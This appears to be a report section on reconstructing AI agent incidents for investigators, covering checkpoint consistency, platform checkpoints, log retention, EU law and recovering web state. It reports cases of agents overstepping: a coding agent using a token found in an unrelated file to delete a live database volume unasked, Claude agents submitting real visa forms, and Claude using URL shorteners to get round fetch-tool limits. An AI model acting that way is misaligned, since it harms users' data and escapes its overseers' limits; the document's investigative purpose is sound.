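On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the model Kimi K3 solved 98.2% of tasks when it could return to these checkpoints after failing, up from 72.3% with a single attempt. But it also received feedback from the tests it had failed, so the improvement doesn't measure how faithful the restored states were. SPROUT couldn't fully restore an ordinary agent that had left a server running.

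### Why every part must come from the same step

The restored parts must all come from the same moment, even if each one is restored correctly. Suppose an agent is adding a loyalty scheme to a shop's software. At 10:02 it runs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure. The script creates a table for loyalty points, then marks the migration as done in a project file. At 10:06 the agent deletes the shop's customer records. Investigators want to restart the run from 10:05. They have the files and the agent's context from that time, but their only database backup is from 10:00.

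In the rerun, the agent looks up a customer's points and gets an error because the table doesn't exist. It runs the migration again, but the migration tool reads the file, finds the migration marked as done and exits. The original agent never faced this contradiction. The rerun agent might wipe and rebuild the database, and an investigator who hadn't noticed the missing table could mistake this for recklessness. Or it might stop and ask the engineer for help, which would make it look more careful than the original. Neither result would help explain why the original agent deleted the records.

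If a log exists, investigators can use it to bring the database forward to 10:05. Otherwise, they could also take the files and context back to 10:00, but the model would then have to work through five more minutes of the task and might never reach the deletion. Matching clock times is only approximate, because an agent can act several times in a second and two machines' clocks may disagree. PostgreSQL lets administrators stop a recovery at a named restore point, so a platform could avoid this problem by creating one after every step.

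Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, require every checkpoint to be "prefix-consistent". They describe a run after action k as Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ), where L is the model's context, F is the files and R is the state of the running programs. All three must belong to the same k. The usual tools each cover only part of this:

| Record | Context | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | No | No |
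| Git | No | Partly | No |
| Snapshot of the container's file layer | No | Yes | No |
| CRIU | No | No | Yes |
| Belayer checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Belayer waits until an action has finished, then pauses every program in the container while it saves the file layer and uses CRIU to save the programs. It marks the checkpoint as ready and links it to the context only after both copies are complete. If something fails midway, the previous checkpoint remains in use. To restore a state, Belayer creates a fresh container and puts the files in place before it restarts the programs, so that they find the files they were using.

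Zhou and colleagues tested this by crashing containers at random moments during three scripted sequences of actions. In all 593 crashes that interrupted a sequence, the restored container completed the remaining actions and ended with the same files and program state as an uninterrupted run. In 63 of them, no checkpoint was ready, so the sequence restarted from the beginning. The test supports the claim that the container's state stays consistent, but it used no live model or outside services.

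In another of their examples, a fault in the environment altered the agent's behaviour. They injected an out-of-memory error, which the model received as an ordinary tool result. The model mistook it for a memory problem in the task and changed its next action, leaving the real bug undiscovered.

Computer scientists had already met this problem in systems of several machines that nobody could stop all at once. *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), by K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport, shows how such machines can save a consistent state while they keep working. If the saved state includes an effect, it must also include the cause. For example, if it shows that one machine has received a message, it must also show that another has sent it. The restored shop breaks this rule because the file marks the migration as done but the database lacks the table.

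Their method works as follows:

1. One machine saves its own state, then sends a marker to each machine it communicates with before it sends anything else.
2. Any machine that receives a marker for the first time saves its own state and sends markers in turn.
3. Each machine also saves any message that reaches it after it has saved its state but before the sender's marker arrives. These messages were in transit when the snapshot began.

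The method assumes that messages between two machines arrive in the order they were sent. The combined snapshot may not match any single instant of the real run, but it is a state the system could have passed through, which is enough for restarting after a crash. An investigator wants the state in which the agent really acted, so pausing everything between actions is better where possible. Neither approach works for outside services, because a payment company won't pause its systems or exchange markers for somebody else's checkpoint.

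### Checkpoints made for other purposes

Belayer and SPROUT are for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks many times. AgentRewind and Waypoint help an agent recover from mistakes or explore alternatives during a task. None of the four restores outside services. Belayer's guarantee applies only if the sandbox prevents the agent from changing anything outside the container. The database incident could not have happened in such a sandbox, because the agent deleted db-east through a cloud provider's API.

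Belayer also chooses when to save a state according to the needs of training. It works while the model is writing its next response and the container would otherwise be idle, and it makes a checkpoint only if

p × C ≥ O,

where p is the probability that the next step crashes, C is the time needed to redo the work since the last checkpoint, and O is the expected delay to the agent. With a 1% risk of a crash and 300 seconds of unsaved work, the expected saving is 3 seconds, so Belayer accepts an expected delay of up to 3 seconds.

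This rule saves a lot of time. In provisional measurements on 128 runs, checkpointing after every action increased the total time by 12.5% with a solid-state drive and 276.7% with a hard disk, compared with runs that had neither crashes nor checkpoints. Belayer's selective rule reduced the increases to 2.1% and 21.6%. But with the hard disk it made only 46 checkpoints, so at least 82 of the 128 runs had none.

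For an investigator, the most valuable checkpoint is the one taken just before a destructive action, even if the risk of a crash is small. It also has to last until somebody notices the harm, but Belayer deletes its checkpoints when this stage of training ends.

### When the incident destroys the evidence

In the PocketOS incident, which AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the backups its owner was relying on. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the service for testing. It found that two credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The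 company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it. Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy the company could recover was three months old.

Crane wrote this before Railway had found the data, so reports based only on his first post overstate the final loss. Tom's Hardware quotes his announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all of it back. Crane also says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Investigators would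 need to reproduce the token's actual permissions, because with a narrower token the agent might have received an error instead of deleting the volume.

For the first weekend, the best backup PocketOS had was three months old. The company restored it so that customers could work, and began to fill the gaps from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment service, kept charging newer customers who had no accounts in the restored database. An investigator who copied the live system that weekend would have had the shop's problem on a larger scale, because the database and Stripe's records differed in ways that they hadn't when the agent acted.

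When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. It also acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything. If the explanation is accurate, the agent didn't know it was destroying live data, but it could still have known it was exceeding its task. To test the guess, investigators could let a rerun agent look up the volume before deleting it. To make the lookup return a realistic answer, they would need Railway's record of which environments used the volume, and recovering the customers' data doesn't restore that record.

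It isn't always clear at first whether deleted data can be recovered. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer deleted a live volume by mistake. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the API call deletes a volume immediately and permanently. PocketOS got its data back after the same kind of call, so investigators should ask about offsite copies before they accept such an answer. Even a surviving backup may be too old for an accurate rerun. Railway's most frequent automatic backup schedule is daily, so a restored database could lack almost a full day of changes.

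A deletion inside a database leaves different evidence from a deleted volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command wiped the main schema of a business's live database. No one in the thread blames an AI agent. Someone explained that the safeguard that saved PocketOS covers deleted volumes, not commands users run inside a database. But the volume and the log on it were intact. The owner had copied the database's files before restarting anything, and began trying to recover the data from the log.

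PostgreSQL's manual also recommends making a copy before restoring a backup. The administrator should save the damaged database's files or, if space is short, at least the log, which may contain changes that never reached the archive. Otherwise a hurried repair can erase the only record of the minutes before the incident. Later work on the repaired database is less likely to destroy that record, because PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline" for the log after each recovery and so doesn't overwrite the archived original. The agent's credentials should not give access to the archive.

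## What do agent platforms save, and for how long?

Investigators can restore a database or a machine only if somebody saved it before the incident. Many agent platforms offer checkpoints, so these are often the first place to look. But companies built checkpoints to help users undo a bad edit or resume a crashed run, and most leave out things investigators would need.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and sorted their checkpoints by what a user gets back after restoring one. Framework checkpoints hold the agent program's record of its own progress, such as messages and intermediate results. Workspace checkpoints hold project files, sometimes with the conversation. Runtime checkpoints hold a complete running environment, including its files, memory and programs. None of them covers outside services or the agent's lasting effects on those services. In the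 invented incident, restoring any of these checkpoints would leave db-east deleted.

### Framework state

A framework is a software library for building agents. LangGraph, one of the best known, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes call a model or use a tool. It runs the graph in rounds called supersteps. After every superstep, LangGraph saves the messages, the intermediate results and the list of nodes to run next, if the developer has turned on persistence. Wu and colleagues found no default limit on how long it keeps them.

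LangGraph's "replay" feature restores an earlier checkpoint and runs everything after it again, rather than returning recorded responses. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns that this repeats model calls and API requests, which may give different results. If investigators used it to restart the database agent from just before the deletion, the model would run again with live tools. If it produced another delete command, the program would send that command to the real cloud provider. To prevent this, investigators would have to redirect the tools to a copy first.

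They can also restart only from points the framework saved. By default, LangGraph treats a nested graph as a single step, so nobody can restart between the nodes inside it. CrewAI, another framework, saves a checkpoint after each task if a developer has turned the feature on. If "clean up the test database" were a single task, the first checkpoint would come after the deletion. Developers can have CrewAI save after every model call instead, but this creates many more files and can slow the program down.

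A CrewAI checkpoint also leaves out some of the agent's safeguards. Developers can write guardrails, which check a task's output, as either plain text or code functions, but CrewAI saves only the text ones. If investigators restore the checkpoint without putting the functions back, the rerun may accept output that the original run would have rejected. A checkpoint may also be missing, because when an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and lets the run continue.

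Microsoft says checkpoints in its Agent Framework capture the entire state of a workflow, and lists auditing among their uses. But developers who write their own components must add code to save and reload each component's data. Developers also choose where to store the checkpoints, and one option keeps them only in memory, so they are lost when the program ends. In LlamaIndex, the developer decides when to take a snapshot, and the whole snapshot fails if it contains a single value that the program can't convert to text.

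### Workspace files

Coding agents usually save project files, often in a "shadow" Git repository separate from the project's own history. Products differ in when they save and which changes they detect.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint before each user prompt. Anthropic says these checkpoints track edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so rewinding won't restore a folder that the agent deleted with a command. Checkpoints also usually omit edits made by the user or by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts. Because a single prompt can start hours of work, the nearest checkpoint may be hours away from the harmful action.

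In one documented version of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, the snapshot covers the whole workspace, so restoring it also reverses the effects of shell commands and any edits the user made by hand. But GitHub notes that the program skips files over 10 MB and creates no snapshot for a step that changes more than 500 files. An agent that damaged a large project in one step could easily pass the 500-file limit.

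Rolling back in that version also permanently deletes the selected snapshot and all later ones, and removes every later message and tool call from the session. A user who rewinds to repair damage therefore erases the session's record of how it happened, so anyone who might want an investigation should copy the session first.

Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, saves at a more useful moment. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it creates a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that changes files, just before the tool runs. The checkpoint contains the project files, the conversation and the pending tool call, so investigators can return to the point where the agent had chosen an edit but not yet made it. However, the feature is off by default, and a tool that only calls a cloud provider's API would not trigger it.

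Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, can save a checkpoint before it changes files or runs a terminal command that it recognises as destructive. It makes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation, so a second destructive command in the same directory and turn has no separate checkpoint. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says the company turned the feature off by default because most users never roll back and the stored files add up. That default is reasonable for an undo feature, but investigators need checkpoints for the rare incidents that most users never experience.

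Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, automatically saves a snapshot after file edits and terminal commands, and links each snapshot to a position in the task history. Wu and colleagues note that users can restore the files, the history or both. Investigators would normally want both, so that the files match the agent's context.

Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, also saves the app's database. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* calls each checkpoint a complete snapshot of the app's files, conversation and database contents. Yet a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and even then it restores only the development database. The live database needs a separate point-in-time recovery. A user who accepted the default would get old files with current data, a mismatch much like the one at the shop with the missing loyalty table.

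The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor. According to an older copy of Cursor's documentation, checkpoints stay on the user's computer, are cleaned up automatically, and contain only the agent's changes to the code. They could not have contained the Railway volume. Users get no restore button for agents that work in Cursor's cloud because the changes happen on a remote machine, according to a reply in the 2026 forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. OpenAI's Codex CLI also had no dependable undo feature in April 2026. *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that an experimental command had disappeared after causing more problems than it solved, and recommended using Git deliberately instead.

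### Full runtimes

Some agents work in rented cloud sandboxes, whose providers can save much more. E2B, for example, can snapshot a sandbox's files and memory, including its running programs. A developer can start many new sandboxes from one snapshot, which is useful for multiple reruns. Taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its active connections.

The developer has to request each snapshot, however, and an E2B sandbox lasts five minutes by default, though the developer can extend the limit. When the time runs out, E2B destroys the sandbox and its contents unless the developer has told it to pause the sandbox instead. A paused sandbox keeps its files and memory indefinitely. Whether investigators can recover the environment may therefore depend on whether the developer changed the default settings before the incident.

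Other products use the word "snapshot" for less. Those from Vercel contain files and installed packages but no memory or running programs.

Evaluators' platforms have similar gaps. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, runs a platform that can save checkpoints containing an agent's transcript, its internal state and selected files from its sandbox. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* says that the feature is off by default and that most agents don't yet support it. The platform saves no checkpoints for those agents, even when the feature is on.

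### Durable execution

A long agent run is expensive to repeat if the program crashes near the end. Durable execution avoids this by saving the result of each completed step. As Lockwood explains, an agent may die after hours of planning and acting, and the saved history lets it skip ahead to where it stopped. Temporal and DBOS both make software for this. Temporal's version works as follows:

1. The developer divides the program into a workflow and activities. The workflow's code must always do the same thing when it gets the same results. The activities contain everything that can vary, such as model calls and API requests.
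2. Whenever an activity finishes, Temporal adds its inputs and result to an event history.
3. After a crash, Temporal runs the workflow's code again from the beginning.
4. When the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal returns the recorded result instead of running the activity again.
5. Once the recorded results run out, the program continues live.

The mechanism is much like replaying a prefix and then letting the agent continue, so an event history can be very useful to investigators. But a recovery system is designed to finish the job from the present state of the world. If the database agent crashed after deleting db-east, the system would return the recorded reply to the deletion call and move on to the next step. Investigators would need db-east as it was before the deletion, but the history contains only the reply.

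The history's level of detail depends on how the developer divided the program into activities. If each model call and tool call is a separate activity, the history resembles a transcript. If the whole agent is one activity, the history may contain only the original request and the final answer.

A badly timed crash can also leave a misleading record. Suppose the cloud provider deletes db-east, but the program crashes before it saves the provider's reply. The recovery system finds no result for that activity and tries again, and the provider returns an error because db-east no longer exists. Investigators who read only the history could conclude that the deletion had failed.

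DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* presents durable execution as a way to investigate agents too. DBOS argues that if a program saves every step in a database, developers can reconstruct the agent's state at any point, branch from a problematic step and test a fix without repeating the whole run. This works well when the fault is in the code around the model. In an example from DBOS, a developer looks through the saved steps and finds that the agent failed because of a validation error. The method is less helpful for working out why the model made a particular choice, because the saved steps only repeat that choice.

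Companies often keep event histories only briefly. Temporal deletes the history of a finished run after a set period. In Tracecat, a security automation product that includes Temporal, the period is 24 hours in some installations and 30 days in others. When Temporal introduced a tool for exporting histories to longer-term storage, its own cloud service kept them for 30 days by default and 90 at most. Temporal's *Archival* describes how companies that run the software themselves can automatically copy finished histories elsewhere.

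### What should a log contain?

Checkpoints are for resuming a run, while logs are for finding out what happened in it. Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators need in three groups:

- **Activity logs:** the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and records from the software around the model. Each entry needs a timestamp and identifiers.
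- **System documentation and access:** descriptions of the system, a log of changes to it, its settings, and access to the model itself.
- **Tool information:** each tool's version, instructions, permissions, errors and stored data about the user, together with its state before, during and after the agent used it.

They also mark which kinds of cause each item can help identify. They link the model's reasoning and actions to all three of their categories: flaws in the system, conditions in its surroundings, and the agent's own errors. They link tool state only to the surroundings. That seems too narrow, because whether an agent overlooked a warning depends partly on whether the tool displayed one. For example, the 40 open connections to db-east are part of a tool's state and also evidence of what the agent could have recognised.

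Tool state is the hardest of these items to recover, because much of it never passes through the model. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example. For db-east, a complete record would look something like this:

| Time | What the agent's log shows | What else investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Size, creation date and 40 connections | The data, the connected programs and the agent's permissions |
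| During | The deletion command and the provider's reply | When the deletion took effect, and what other programs were writing at the time |
| After | Any later error messages | Which backups survived, and which programs failed |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record how the agent gained access to each tool, such as with credentials from the user or developer, through an account the agent created itself, or without credentials because the tool needs none. None of these examples fits the PocketOS incident, where the agent found a token in an unrelated file. A log that recorded only "valid token" would omit where the agent found it, which is an important fact in the case.

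When an agent works in the user's own browser, the user may be the only one who knows which cookies were active or which terms somebody accepted in an earlier session. A developer who supplies the browser can record these details. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer them, as ordinary software does when it offers to send a crash report.

Many companies collect their logs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. As of 2025, its conventions for generative AI made message content optional. By default, a program following them records details such as the model name, the timing and the amount of text, but not the instructions, messages, tool inputs or tool results. A company could see that its agent used a deletion tool at 10:05 but not which database the agent named. The logs in Khatchadourian's study had much the same gap.

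In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for detailed logs in a different setting, the tests that companies use to measure agents. These tests usually report only whether the agent succeeded. But an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it, and only the log of its reasoning can show the difference.

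In their main case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and look up bookings in a simulated database. They searched the logs for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They had language models judge whether the marking was correct, then checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. When these tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

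Removing tasks that almost every agent fails would raise the average even if nothing was wrong with the tasks, so the size of the increase is weak evidence. The faults themselves matter more, because they show that many of the agents' apparent failures were caused by their environment. To find these faults, Kirgis and colleagues had to compare the agents' actions with the full policy, the customer's instructions and the data. An investigator who has only a record of the agent's actions can't make that comparison.

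### The stored conversation and the model's context

A stored conversation can be complete and still differ from what the model received. Once a session grows too long, the program replaces older messages in the model's context with a summary. In Claude Code, users can also request this. Anthropic explains that the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where the agent can still consult them.

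Suppose the database agent read a message early in a long session saying that db-east went live in the spring. Two hours later, the program summarised the session and left that detail out, and the agent then deleted db-east. The message was no longer in the agent's context by then, so unless the log shows that the agent looked it up again, the better explanation is that it didn't know db-east was live. An investigator may still conclude that the agent knew and went ahead, because the full transcript includes the message.

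Resampling from the full transcript would make the mistake harder to spot, because the warning would be back in the context. The model might then propose the deletion much less often, and the investigator could decide that the original run was a fluke. A rerun needs the exact summary the model received, because a new one generated from the old messages might keep the detail that the original dropped.

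Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, even without summaries. The task may come from one organisation, the tools and prompts from a framework, and further instructions from the model's provider. Each may log only its own part. The safest record is the request in its final form, saved just before it reaches the model.

Saving every request in full takes a lot of space, because each one repeats most of the one before. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. If a run has 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the messages come to 1 million tokens in total. The full contexts, without any shortening, come to

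2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 125,250 ≈ 250 million tokens.

A logger can avoid most of this by storing each message once, storing each summary as its own message, and saving with each model call an ordered list of the messages it included. Investigators can then rebuild any context exactly, which they can't do if the logger saves only the conversation as the user sees it.

### How long do the records last?

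The default lifetimes vary from minutes to indefinitely:

| Record | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| E2B sandbox | Five minutes, then destroyed |
| E2B sandbox, if paused, or a snapshot of it | No limit |
| Files in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon (off by default) | Until the session ends |
| Files in Hermes (off by default) | The last 20 checkpoints per project, up to 500 MB across all projects |
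| Files in Claude Code | The last 100 checkpoints in a session, until about 30 days after the last save |
| Files in Cline | No limit |
| LangGraph checkpoints, if persistence is on | No limit |
| Temporal history in Tracecat | 24 hours or 30 days, depending on the installation |
| Anthropic's copy of inputs and outputs, as of mid-2025 | 30 days |

The Kiro entry comes from Kiro's own list of the feature's limitations. If someone discovers the harm 45 days later, the records most likely to survive are Cline's files, LangGraph's checkpoints and any E2B sandbox that someone paused or copied, but none of them would contain db-east.

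Ezell and colleagues reviewed providers' terms in 2025 and found that Anthropic could keep data for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and longer where the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored no inputs or outputs by default.

Companies have good reasons to keep logs only briefly. An agent's logs can contain private messages, passwords, business secrets and the personal data of people who never used the agent. If the database agent had looked at ten rows of db-east, its log would now contain ten customers' records. A thief could steal any extra copy, or an employee could misuse it, and a customer who later asks the company to delete their data may not know that the log exists. Storage also costs money, and confidentiality agreements may forbid a company to keep certain records or share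 them with outside investigators.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited time and extend it if an incident needs investigation. Developers would keep logs longer from the start for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or do other work where incidents are more likely or more serious. This is a sensible compromise, but the extension helps only if somebody notices the harm before the first period ends. An agent that corrupts a few records a day could easily go undetected for more than a month.

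Redaction can reduce the privacy risk, but careless redaction may remove the evidence. If a program replaces both "db-east" and "db-west" with "[database]", nobody can tell whether the agent confused them. Consistent labels, such as "database A" and "database B", preserve the distinction without revealing the real names. For information that nobody can safely disguise, Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts instead of publishing them.

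Zero-retention agreements are harder to reconcile with investigation. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Vetting customers may well deter people who intend harm, but it would do little to stop a trustworthy company's agent from deleting the wrong database. The customer may still have its own records. Gemini CLI, for example, stores its checkpoints on the user's machine. However, an agent with broad access to that machine could delete or alter them, which is less of a risk when someone else holds the records.

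### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act doesn't require them to save the databases or files that a system acted on. An agent that tidies up a company's databases usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so even the six-month rule might not apply to it.

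The Act also protects some evidence after a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. An urgent repair to an agent's instructions might be such a change. But the rule covers only the AI system, so it would not have stopped Railway, which provided cloud storage and not the agent, from changing its API a few days after the PocketOS deletion.

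Under the original timetable, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, so a company's obligations after an incident depend on the timetable in force at the time.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must report serious incidents whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which calls for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". With that wording, a provider that had already deleted the logs under its normal retention policy could report a short, incomplete chain of events and still meet this part of the draft.

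## How can web pages and third-party services be recovered?

A company can restore its own database if it made a copy, but it doesn't control public websites or payment services. Their owners keep changing them after the incident and may not have kept earlier versions.

These services also respond differently to different visitors. A shop may show one price to a returning customer and another to a new customer abroad. Many APIs limit how often each customer can call, so a request may fail even though it would have succeeded a minute earlier. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a user's past orders before giving advice. When the API's limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator who reran that case when there were fewer calls would see the lookup succeed and the fault disappear. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers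 to record such errors, along with the information each service could use to personalise its answers, such as the location and history of the user or the agent.

Opening the same page today is thus a poor way to find out what an agent saw, so investigators need a record made at the time.

### Recordings from the agent's side

The most complete record is the network traffic. To display one page, a browser may send a hundred requests for text, images, scripts and the data those scripts load. A recorder between the agent and the network can save each request and its reply. Most traffic is encrypted, so the recorder has to decrypt each message and encrypt it again before passing it on, as Mudasiru's agrepl does. A browser can later load the page from the recording without a network connection, and investigators can look at parts the agent never scrolled to.

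This is useful because the page and the text that reached the model often differ. Many tools for fetching pages convert them to plain text and cut them off at a maximum length. Suppose the wiki page in the database incident had ended with a note about the swap, and the tool had cut the page before the note. An investigator who looked only at the wiki would think that the agent had read the warning and ignored it. Comparing the traffic with the transcript would show that the note never reached the model, so the company would need to repair the tool.

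A recording exists only if somebody switched the recorder on before the incident, and it can still have gaps. Web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers never pass through the company's recorder. The recording covers only the pages that the agent opened, and it contains passwords and login cookies that the company has to protect. Even if a page is unchanged, requests may not match the recording, because scripts can put the current time or a random number into them. According to Mudasiru, two runs can also differ because of headers added by content delivery networks, which serve copies of a site from many locations. To handle header differences, agrepl separates meaningful ones from noise.

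Investigators who lack recorded traffic may still have the agent's log. An agent that operates a browser usually receives a screenshot at each step, a text description of the page's structure, or both. A screenshot preserves the layout but covers only the visible part of the page. The description includes button labels and text further down the page, but it can omit words inside images and include elements that the page hid from human visitors. For resampling, investigators need whichever form the model received, since a model might overlook a warning in small grey type in a screenshot but notice it in the description.

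Neither form responds to a click. If the original agent pressed "Submit" and the rerun agent presses "Cancel", the log doesn't contain the page that should load next.

### Public web archives

Archives such as the Internet Archive save dated copies of public pages from time to time. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived versions of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. This works well because documentation is usually the same for every reader. Archives are much less useful for pages behind a login, and they don't include internal wikis. For a personalised page, the archive has the version served to an anonymous crawler at the crawler's location.

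An archived page can also combine parts from different dates. The archive's program downloads the main page first and the images and other parts later, sometimes much later, but the archive displays them all under the main page's date. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, examined an archived weather forecast dated 9 December 2004. The page had 128 embedded parts, including these:

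| Part of the page | When the archive captured it |
|---|---|
| An advertisement for the weather site | 1.8 months before the main page |
| The site's logo | 18 days before |
| The "mostly cloudy" icon | 10 hours after |
| The satellite image | 9 months after |
| An insurance banner | 1.3 years after |
| A logo from an advertising server | 8.1 years after |
| A thumbnail picture | Never |

The captures of the page's parts spanned 8.3 years, and the archive had no copy of 34 parts. The satellite image was from the following year and showed clear weather, but the icons beside it showed cloud and rain. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the captures making up a page commonly spanned weeks or months in their data, with many pages spanning more than a year and a few more than ten.

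A long gap doesn't prove that a part is wrong, because a logo may stay the same for a decade. Nor does a short gap prove that it is right, since a part can change within seconds. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore also use the date on which the web server reported that the part had last changed. Let T₀ be the time when the archive captured the main page, T the time when it captured the part, and L the part's last change. Then:

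- If L ≤ T₀ < T, the part already existed in this form when the archive captured the main page, so the two belong together.
- If T₀ < L ≤ T, the part changed in between, and the archived combination is wrong.
- If T < T₀, the part may have changed again before the archive reached the main page. Ainsworth and colleagues call the combination "possibly coherent" if the server supplied L.
- If the server supplied no L, and the two capture times differ, they call it "probably violative". Servers usually omit the date when they generate a part on demand, so it is likely to vary.

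In a follow-up study, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), the same researchers found that at most 17.9% of the archived pages they examined were both complete and consistent in time. When they ignored missing parts, the figure was at most 38.7%.

Many of these errors wouldn't affect an agent, particularly one that reads only text and never sees the icons. But many current pages load their prices, stock levels or notices separately from the main page, so the mismatch can also appear in the text.

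The same test helps when the agent's visit fell between two captures. Suppose an agent opened a page on 15 June and the archive has copies from 1 June and 1 July. If the July copy has a last-change date of 20 May, the agent saw that version, provided the date is reliable and the site shows everyone the same page. If the date is 20 June, the July copy is too new. The June copy may then be the right one, but the page could also have changed between 1 June and the agent's visit.

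### Records that the service holds

Some services keep their own history. A wiki normally stores every revision of a page, so someone investigating the database incident could open the version that was current on the day of the deletion.

Restoring a page from a site's own stored history can produce a page that never existed. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) assesses an extension for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, that is meant to retrieve pages as they stood on a chosen date. The extension retrieved the right text and templates (reusable blocks of content), but it used the current images, scripts and stylesheets. MediaWiki had stored the older versions of these, so a correct page was possible in principle.

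Suppose the text and the diagram on the company's wiki page both wrongly identified db-east as the test database when the agent read them, and somebody corrected the diagram after the deletion. An investigator who opens the old revision sees the original text above the corrected diagram, which labels db-east as live. The agent would seem to have read two conflicting statements and chosen the convenient one, when it is much more likely that it didn't know the database was live.

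Other services keep order histories, access logs or received messages. A company can usually download those that belong to its own account, but for the rest it needs the owner's cooperation or a legal order. These records document what the service received better than what it displayed. A shop's records will show that an agent bought a non-refundable ticket, but they may not show which of two page designs being tested that day the agent saw, or how prominently each one mentioned refunds.

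### Working copies of whole sites

A rerun agent may visit pages that nobody recorded. It then needs a working site, which investigators can run on their own machines.

Researchers already build working versions of websites to test web agents. *WebArena* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a content management system, all filled with realistic data, along with a map and an offline encyclopedia. An agent can search, post messages and place orders. Afterwards the researchers reset the sites from stored copies, so the next agent starts from the same state.

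These copies, though, imitate a kind of site rather than a particular company's site on a particular day. They have no other customers who might buy the last item in stock, no puzzles that block automated visitors, and no bank to process payments at checkout. Most of these omissions make a benchmark's comparison between agents fairer, but any of the missing features could have caused the incident under investigation.

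A page's failure to load can also be part of an incident's cause. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), a brief trade-press account, reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website in May and August 2026, after the task's practice environments failed to load. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms only that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and doesn't name the organisations involved. If Cross is right, an investigator who gave the rerun agent a working practice site would remove the condition that preceded the submissions. The rerun would need to reproduce the original failure, whether that was a blank page, an error message or a long wait.

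If the site's owner cooperates, a copy of the real software with data from the day of the incident is far better than an imitation, but few investigators will get such a copy from a large company.

### Reads and writes

Investigators can answer an agent's read requests from a recording as often as they like, because reading returns information without changing the service. A write, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a database, does change something, and restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo that change.

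Reading from a service can also change its state. A read may use up part of a daily allowance, mark a message as seen or invalidate a single-use link. Anthropic's report describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool. Creating a short link leaves a new record with another company, even if the agent creates it only to read a page.

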